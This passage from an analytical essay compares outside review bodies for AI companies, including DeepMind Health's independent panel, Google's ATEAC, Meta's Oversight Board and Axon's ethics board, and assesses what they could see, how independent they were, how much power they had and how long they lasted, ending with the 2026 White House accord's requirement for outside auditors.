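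Bryson is persuasive about the purpose of the meeting. She is less persuasive about its likely effect, because her conclusion requires Google to have changed the policy after hearing the criticism, and it had no obligation to do so or even to tell anyone what the criticism was. Her reply to the complaint about James has a similar gap. If a council has no power, much of its value to the company lies in the reputations of the people on it, and then it is reasonable for others to object to who they are. Nor did it help that, as Common Dreams reported, Bryson defended her decision to stay by saying she knew "worse about one of the other people". (In a postscript of 2024 she quoted an account of how Trump's allies had attacked James's leadership of Heritage, which suggests James was less of a partisan than her critics assumed. It doesn't touch their complaint about her views on trans people.)

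The two sides disagreed less than it seems about whether the council should exist. The letter asked Google to remove James, not to abolish ATEAC. Google could have replaced her, or kept her and accepted its staff's anger, and in either case the other members could have read the face recognition policy in April. Removing her would have done some harm, since the others would have learned that they could lose their seats over their opinions. But Google chose to end the whole council, and I think Bryson's complaint about what the public lost should be directed mainly at the company.

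Google's staff had more influence over ATEAC than its members ever had over Google, though some employees may have suffered for it. Meredith Whittaker, who led Google's Open Research project, had signed the letter. In emails quoted by the AI Now Institute, which she co-founded, she wrote that after the council ended she was told to abandon her work on AI ethics if she wanted to stay at Google.

### The three bodies side by side

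| | DeepMind Health panel | Ethics & Society fellows | ATEAC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appointed the members | DeepMind | DeepMind | Google |
| What they could see | DeepMind Health's contracts, software and logs of access to patient data | The unit's research plans | Policies that Google chose to show them, beginning with a draft on face recognition |
| Whether they had to publish | Yes, a report every year | No, though the unit promised to publish its research | No, though Google planned to publish a summary |
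| What power they had | To investigate, hire experts and publish criticism | To advise on research | To advise on policy |
| How they ended | Closed after DeepMind announced that Streams would move to Google | Unit faded, with no clear end date | Google abolished it before its first meeting |

Only the panel could find out what its company had done and then tell the public. *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* (Suleyman and King, 2017) described the panel's "full access to our work" as very unusual for a technology company, and the comparison with the other two bodies supports this. ATEAC would have advised Google before it made decisions, which is consultation in Bovens's terms, and the fellows advised on research that was mostly about AI in general. In a passage quoted by Boing Boing, Piper wanted Google's next attempt at such a body to make specific recommendations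 in public, and Google to say whether it had followed them and why. The panel and DeepMind Health had been doing roughly that since 2017.

The difference probably comes from what each company needed. DeepMind Health could not work without patient records, so it had to convince hospitals and patients that it could be trusted with them, and an outside report could help. A research unit needs good advice and academic credibility, and a company drafting a policy needs someone to find flaws in it. Outsiders can help with either without reading the company's contracts.

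But none of the three could continue once the company no longer wanted it. DeepMind could treat the panel as unsuitable once Streams had a new owner, Ethics & Society was a department of the firm whose technology it studied, and Google dissolved ATEAC with a few sentences on a blog. The 2014 ethics board may have been harder to dissolve, if a contract did back it. But any such contract would have been between DeepMind and Google, so the public could not have enforced it or known if the two companies had agreed to ignore it.

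## What participants and critics concluded about outside review, 2017–2026

Most outside comment was favourable when the panel published its first report in July 2017. Huppert hoped in his foreword that other organisations would take "such a bold step towards transparency". Hetan Shah, executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies working with sensitive data should do the same. He praised the panel's access, its budget and its freedom from non-disclosure agreements. Nicola Perrin of Understanding Patient Data, a group concerned with how the health service uses records, thought the members had "not been afraid to ask critical questions".

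Few companies set up similar bodies. A year later the panel knew of only one, the Guardian Council of Yoti, a British company that verifies people's identities online.

Phil Booth, who coordinates medConfidential, gave the harshest verdict on the first report, saying the reviewers had managed not to criticise DeepMind by avoiding everything it had done wrong. He exaggerated, since they did complain about the unclear 2015 agreement and the company's silence about Google, but his criticism is fair when applied to the decision to take the records.

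medConfidential also released an email that Huppert had sent it in July 2016, a year before the panel reported. He wrote that part of the panel's job was to check DeepMind's handling of patients' records against "the highest ethical and regulatory standards". He added that the company had so far been honest in its comments, and that the reviewers believed it was willing to stay within the law. If a chair vouches for a company that early, it becomes awkward for the panel to find fault later.

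Some of the criticism was about the panel's expertise. The reviewers had written that there must be a way to test software without compromising confidential records. medConfidential replied that such methods already existed and pointed to a test system from Cerner, whose software the Royal Free used. Jon Baines had urged DeepMind to appoint a data protection specialist, who might have told the panel about these methods.

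### What Huppert and Suleyman concluded

In June 2018 Huppert told BloombergQuint that DeepMind was doing "an excellent job overall", though he worried about its owner. He was glad DeepMind planned to charge the NHS something, because he wanted the work to last, but he thought hospitals should learn the terms before they depended on a system they could not afford.

Privacy International's *DeepMind ethics panel warns of potential for Alphabet monetisation demands*, which summarises a *Financial Times* article, reports Huppert's warning that Alphabet might push DeepMind to exploit its access to data for monopoly profits. To prevent this, he wanted DeepMind to commit itself to being either a non-profit or a business with reasonable profits. Suleyman had assured him that DeepMind was independent of Alphabet and Google when it came to sharing data. Huppert wanted that assurance made binding and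 public so that people could be certain it would outlast Suleyman. Five months later DeepMind announced that Streams would move to Google, and in 2019 Suleyman left DeepMind for a policy job at its parent company.

Huppert stayed on as an ordinary reviewer after he gave up the chair, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. In 2019, when the press reported disputes over the reviewers' access, he replied that members "were told a huge amount of stuff". That is probably true, but they may still not have been told the things that mattered. Techzine reported that several members would have liked to advise on the move to Google.

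The reviewers also did not always put questions to DeepMind. According to Quartz, Huppert told journalists at the launch of the first report that the company had hoped to use AI at the Royal Free but backed off when it found the NHS's data in poor condition. He called this his "interpretation", and the panel had not asked the company about it.

The panel was supposed to write a final report on the lessons it had learned. Techzine, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that the report would include recommendations for setting up such panels better. No public copy seems to exist, and the panel may never have published it. Huppert does not seem to have assessed the panel in public since 2019, and his biography at ai@cam, Cambridge University's AI programme, mentions only that he chaired it. The missing report matters because the members knew which of their requests DeepMind had not met, and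 their two annual reports contain little about that.

Suleyman became much more pessimistic about outside oversight. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, he said he had spent a huge amount of his time at DeepMind trying to make external oversight a core part of how it was governed, and that this had been painful. "Naturally, power doesn't want that," he said.

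His main example was ATEAC, Google's 2019 advisory council. He admitted that its members could not have blocked a technology and would have depended on what the company showed them, but he still thought it a significant step. He blamed its collapse on a campaign to "cancel" Kay Coles James. Some of his details are doubtful. For example, he counted nine members, but Google had named eight. His explanation also doesn't apply to the health panel, which was not brought down by any such campaign. DeepMind had signalled the panel's end four months before Google announced ATEAC.

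### Who chooses the reviewers and who pays them

Shah's one reservation about the panel in 2017 was the lack of open applications, which he thought would bring in more diverse and more talented people. In April 2018, Powles and Hodson accused DeepMind of favouring its own views and those of "self-selected advisors" while trying to discredit outsiders. They did not single out the panel, but the phrase fits it because Suleyman had picked every member.

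Suleyman explained in the first annual report that DeepMind had chosen the panel by deciding which fields it needed, such as clinical outcomes and the way people use equipment, and then looking for outstanding people in each. This let the company's blind spots shape the panel. DeepMind admitted after the Information Commissioner's ruling that it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". A company that underestimates a subject is unlikely to look for an expert in it, and no data protection specialist joined the first panel.

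A company can reply that it needs reviewers who understand its work and whom its staff will talk to. That justifies giving it some say, perhaps the right to object to a candidate for stated reasons, but not the final decision. Open applications alone would not have solved the problem, since DeepMind could have advertised widely and still chosen the reviewers it was most comfortable with.

The members' honorarium probably mattered less to the panel's independence than its reliance on DeepMind to fund any large investigation. The honorarium was too modest to buy the opinion of a venture capitalist or a former member of parliament.

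*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices involved in creating a board, including what it should be responsible for, what legal form it should take, who should sit on it, how it should make decisions and whether they should be binding, and what resources it needs. The paper divides a board's responsibilities into its purpose, rights and duties, which a company would normally write into a charter or bylaws. In those terms, the DeepMind panel had generous rights and one duty, to publish a report each year. The company had too few duties, because nothing obliged it to keep the panel going.

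Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether the company should remove posts from Facebook and Instagram, is an example of a more separate arrangement. In 2019 the company, then called Facebook, committed $130 million to an irrevocable trust that pays for the board. Facebook chose the first co-chairs, who then helped choose the other members. The board has overturned the company's decision in most of the cases it has ruled on, so its origins have not made it deferential. But it picks its own cases and tends to pick contentious ones, and overruling Meta about a single post has little effect on the company. The trust also needed more money in 2022, which Meta provided.

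The DeepMind panel worried that if a foundation paid its members, a third party would be saving DeepMind money. A trust funded by the company would also have addressed this concern. The panel's budget was small enough that DeepMind could have paid for ten years in advance.

### Whether freedom to speak costs access

Suleyman argued in 2017 that DeepMind should do without non-disclosure agreements because, if it expected good people to trust it, it should trust them. The obvious objection is that a company will show less to people who can repeat what they see to a journalist.

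The panel's experience supports the objection only in part. The reviewers were free to speak publicly and still had access to DeepMind's contracts and daily work. They had less access to its corporate strategy and never learned its business model, though it may not have had one. A company planning a reorganisation is unlikely to confide in nine people who can speak to the press at any time.

By 2023 Suleyman preferred that outsiders testing AI models keep what they learned confidential. He told 80,000 Hours that academics were a poor choice, because a doctoral student with inside knowledge might soon go to work for a competitor. He and Jen Easterly, then head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, had discussed using security consultants, who test computer systems by trying to break into them. These consultants already have clearance and a commercial reason to stay discreet, yet they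 can state publicly whether a company meets a standard.

This is close to what First Base Technologies did for the panel in 2017, and it works well for narrow questions. It would have worked badly for the Royal Free records, where the question was whether DeepMind should have held data on 1.6 million people. There was no agreed standard to test that against, and nobody needed a cleared specialist to find out that DeepMind held the data.

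A recent assessment of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was a more ambitious attempt to combine secrecy with public judgement. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR still said publicly that an earlier Anthropic risk report had understated the acceleration.

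Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, and Anthropic, the company under review, decided which parts. But they know what METR and Anthropic disagreed about. The DeepMind reviewers had far more freedom but used less of it, since they kept their reported disputes about access private. A reviewer can accept secrecy about evidence if the company has a good reason for it, but secrecy about conclusions would be much worse because nobody outside could react to them.

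Giving chosen reviewers access also does little for everyone else. DeepMind maintained that people could verify access to patient data through an audit, but Powles and Hodson wrote that both the company and the Royal Free had rebuffed their many attempts to have an audit done and see the results. The panel invited suggestions from the public in its first report, but it would have been more useful to critics if it had taken their questions to DeepMind and published the answers.

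### Whether criticism is enough without power

The panel could not order DeepMind to do anything. King presented this kind of scrutiny as valuable in itself, writing in reply to the second report that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". He was right about the details of the app, where DeepMind had no strong reason to resist criticism, but two years of complaints about its relationship with Google produced very little.

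Making the panel's recommendations binding would have let nine unelected people who met four times a year overrule a hospital about the software its doctors use, and they should not have that power. Huppert made a better proposal when he asked DeepMind to bind itself to its promises. The hospitals or a court could then have held DeepMind to them without giving the reviewers control of the company.

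Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, was a harder test of whether criticism could influence a company. It set up an AI ethics board in 2018, and the next year it followed the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Within weeks, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project within days of announcing it.

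The board's advice failed, but its members then got much of what they wanted by resigning publicly. This worked because people knew what they had advised and could see that the company had ignored it. Resignation only works once, though, and it left the company with a board of three. It also works only if the company still wants a board. If the DeepMind reviewers had all resigned in November 2018, they would have left a panel that Google had already decided it was unlikely to need.

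Even a review body with binding powers can lack control over a company's important decisions. Meta must follow the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, but it can reject the board's policy recommendations. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. That April, the board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure.

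### Outliving a change of owner

In December 2018, a British health minister, Lord O'Shaughnessy, promised to ask Google why it had halted the panel and how it meant to replace it. Parallel Parliament's *DeepMind* (2018) reproduces his written answer. No law required Google to have a panel, and the company does not seem to have announced a replacement.

Suleyman had sought a more durable arrangement for DeepMind as a whole. He told 80,000 Hours that the plan was to turn it into a "global interest company" with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. It would have been a company limited by guarantee, a form British charities often use because it has no shareholders. Its charter would have included a mission to develop AGI ethically and safely. He said Alphabet "got cold feet" when it saw what happened to ATEAC. That may have been what finally decided it, but Alphabet already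 had reason enough to refuse, since the plan would have meant giving up control of one of the world's leading AI companies.

He also said that "in a way DeepMind was never independent". He was talking about control of the company, not access to patient data, so the remark does not prove that his assurances to Huppert were false. But it does show why Huppert was right to want them in writing. A subsidiary can make promises in good faith and be unable to keep them if its parent changes its mind.

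The simplest protection would have been for the hospitals to make independent review a condition of their contracts with DeepMind, with a right to withdraw if it stopped. Google would then have had to keep the panel, replace it, or persuade each hospital to do without one. This would not have worked for ATEAC or for METR's assessment of Anthropic, because neither had a customer in the same position. It would suit a company that sells AI to public bodies, because those bodies can refuse to sign.

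### The auditors due by the end of 2026

The newest arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that several AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six of the companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

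Since the companies will hire the auditors, they will presumably choose and pay them, as DeepMind did with its panel. An auditor that wants its contract renewed has more to lose by being harsh than Huppert's volunteers did. The White House could reduce this problem by approving a list of auditors or by assigning them to companies itself.

The timing is also odd. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. Until then, an auditor will not know what standard to measure a company against.

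It is unclear whether the public will see what the auditors find. If the reports go only to the companies, the auditors will be consultants. If the White House sees them too, it can press a company that does badly, but outsiders will not know whether it has done so. DeepMind's panel had to publish a report every year, and the accord would be much stronger if the auditors had to do the same, even with redactions as heavy as Anthropic's.
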